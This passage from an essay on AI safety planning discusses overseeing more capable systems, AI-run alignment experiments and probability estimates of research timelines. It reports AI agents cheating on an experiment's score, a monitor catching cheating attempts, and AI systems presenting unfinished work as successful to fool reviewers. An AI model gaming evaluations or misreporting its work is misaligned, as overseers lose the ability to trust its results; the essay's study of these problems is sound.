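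**Assuring a system more capable than its overseers** has the fewest features of an early goal. Hubinger says developers currently fix faults by reading what a model did and judging whether it was wrong, which won't work once they can't understand what it did. One proposed solution is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make, for example by having two AI systems debate until they reach a single point of disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, and that there is no good existing way to combine answers whose errors are related. *Returning to ARC* adds that even people optimistic about monitoring and control usually expect them to fail when humans can't recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and several methods could fail at about the same time, so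 using them all together may give less protection than it seems to.

These placements are judgements, and researchers could change a goal's placement by changing how they test it. For example, if planted aims turn out to resemble natural ones closely, detecting hidden aims will become much more like a checkable goal.

### What AI researchers can speed up

The best evidence about AI research labour comes from an experiment on a miniature version of the overseer problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using a weak model to teach a stronger one, with the weak model standing in for people. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

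(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could score at most 80, then the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap when it scores 75 after the weak teaching.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97. The copies worked about 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which they had worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full training system.

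Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. Anthropic had also deliberately picked a problem with one objective score, which most alignment problems lack. In real oversight of a superhuman system, nobody would know the student's best possible score.

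In August, Anthropic ran an experiment closer to real development. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that in 60 hours Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used only about 2,000 training examples. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

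The same project, in which AI agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, shows how checking can become the weak point. A monitor read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. The monitor was Opus 4.8, which had also done much of the research, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that the agents failed to recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

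Results without an objective score are harder to trust. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems sometimes write up unfinished work so persuasively that AI reviewers believe it succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that kind of cheating. Anthropic's researchers concluded from the weak-teacher experiment that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations (Anthropic).

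How much AI labour can help depends on the size of that bottleneck. Suppose, using invented percentages, that AI makes most alignment research a hundred times faster, but people must still do the remaining 20%, which consists of difficult judgements. The research as a whole then goes only 4.8 times faster. If people must do only 2%, it goes 34 times faster. Leike says judgements of taste take up only a very small fraction of his colleagues' time, which supports the larger speedup. But a hundred times as many results could need far more judging than researchers do now, and a reader commenting on his essay argues that judgement is hard to separate out, since even writing code involves choosing what to measure and which patterns to report.

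AI labour should therefore help most with fixed tests, and substantially with finding attacks and planted aims. AI can propose many methods for overseeing more capable systems, but people can't yet reliably tell which would work.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a safety team has five years to solve a problem and estimates that it will need all five. Suppose also that some features are typical of goals reached later than estimated, and others of goals reached earlier. Of the goals with the first kind of feature, 15% are reached within their estimate, compared with 85% of those with the second. The features have to be visible in advance, because sorting goals by their results would give 0% and 100%.

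If w is the probability that the problem is of the late type, the chance of finishing in time is 0.85 − 0.70w.

| Probability that the problem is of the late type | Chance of finishing within five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 15% |

Each additional ten percentage points of probability on the late type lowers the team's expected chance of success by seven points. If two readers accept the same history but one gives the late type a 25% probability and the other gives it 75%, their estimates of the team's chances will differ by a factor of two.

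Someone who distrusts both records might use a log-uniform prior, which gives each tenfold range of difficulty the same probability. If difficulty ranges from 1 to 1,000 years, the chance of success within five years is log(5)/log(1,000), or about 23%. Being 88% sure that the problem is of the late type gives the same chance.

The log-uniform prior gives the team only a 23% chance because it does not use the team's estimate and has a median of about 32 years. Widening the range around a median of five years would leave the chance at 50%, and if the median were longer than five years, widening the range would raise the chance. The result also depends on the prior's upper limit, which nobody knows. Lowering that limit to 100 years raises the chance to 35%, and raising it to 10,000 years lowers the chance to 17%.

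The parts of AI safety also have to work together. Suppose passing a fixed test has a 10% chance of being a late-type goal, and assuring a more capable system has a 90% chance. Their chances of being finished are then 78% and 22%. If a safe release needs both, its chance is at most 22%. If the two outcomes are independent, its chance is 17%, and early success on the fixed test would raise it only to 22%.

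All these calculations assume that the team can tell when it has finished, as does Cotton-Barratt when he rules out low difficulties after a period without success. If the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe are common, some teams will believe they have finished when they haven't, so a team will be more likely to announce a solution on time than to have one.

### Beliefs and plans

A person can think that AI safety is probably manageable and still prepare mainly for the case where it isn't. Suppose preparing takes 1 unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 20 units if the problem turns out to be hard. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a hard problem is above 5%, so someone who puts that chance at 20% should prepare, even while believing that the problem is probably manageable.

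Anthropic's 2023 document follows similar reasoning. It says the company should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it has sufficient evidence that it is not. This rule is about how to act, and the same document calls a wide range of scenarios plausible. Similarly, Hubinger approves of current models, but in September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A risk that high is enough to justify expensive precautions.

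High stakes don't justify every precaution, though. If the same preparation reduced the chance of the loss by only a tenth, it would prevent an expected loss of 2 units instead of 20, and would be worthwhile only if the hard case were at least 50% likely. In the most pessimistic scenarios, where safety is unsolvable, more safety research would not prevent the loss. Anthropic therefore planned to aim its research mostly at the intermediate scenarios, where research could make the most difference, and to raise the alarm if evidence pointed to a pessimistic one.

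Timing can also give people reason to work on scenarios they don't think are most likely. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, people should favour earlier work and risks that might come early, because more people will probably work on the later risks and each extra person tends to add less. A researcher who expects superintelligence in twenty years may therefore do more good by preparing for its arrival in five. Hubinger also argues that people should study the hardest parts of alignment now, even if AI will eventually do most of the work. Otherwise they won't know what to ask AI to do or how to judge the results, and a race between companies may leave too little time to learn later.

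Developers can also change how much time safety research has. With the log-uniform prior from 1 to 1,000 years, extending the deadline from five years to ten raises the chance of success from 23% to 33%, and each further doubling adds ten points. Pachocki wants slowdowns to become commonplace until developers share safety standards, because he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its systems responsibly at full speed for much longer. He considers the strongest argument for continuing quickly to be that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other people's systems. A slowdown that applied only to the most careful developers could give them more time for research but leave them with weaker defences.
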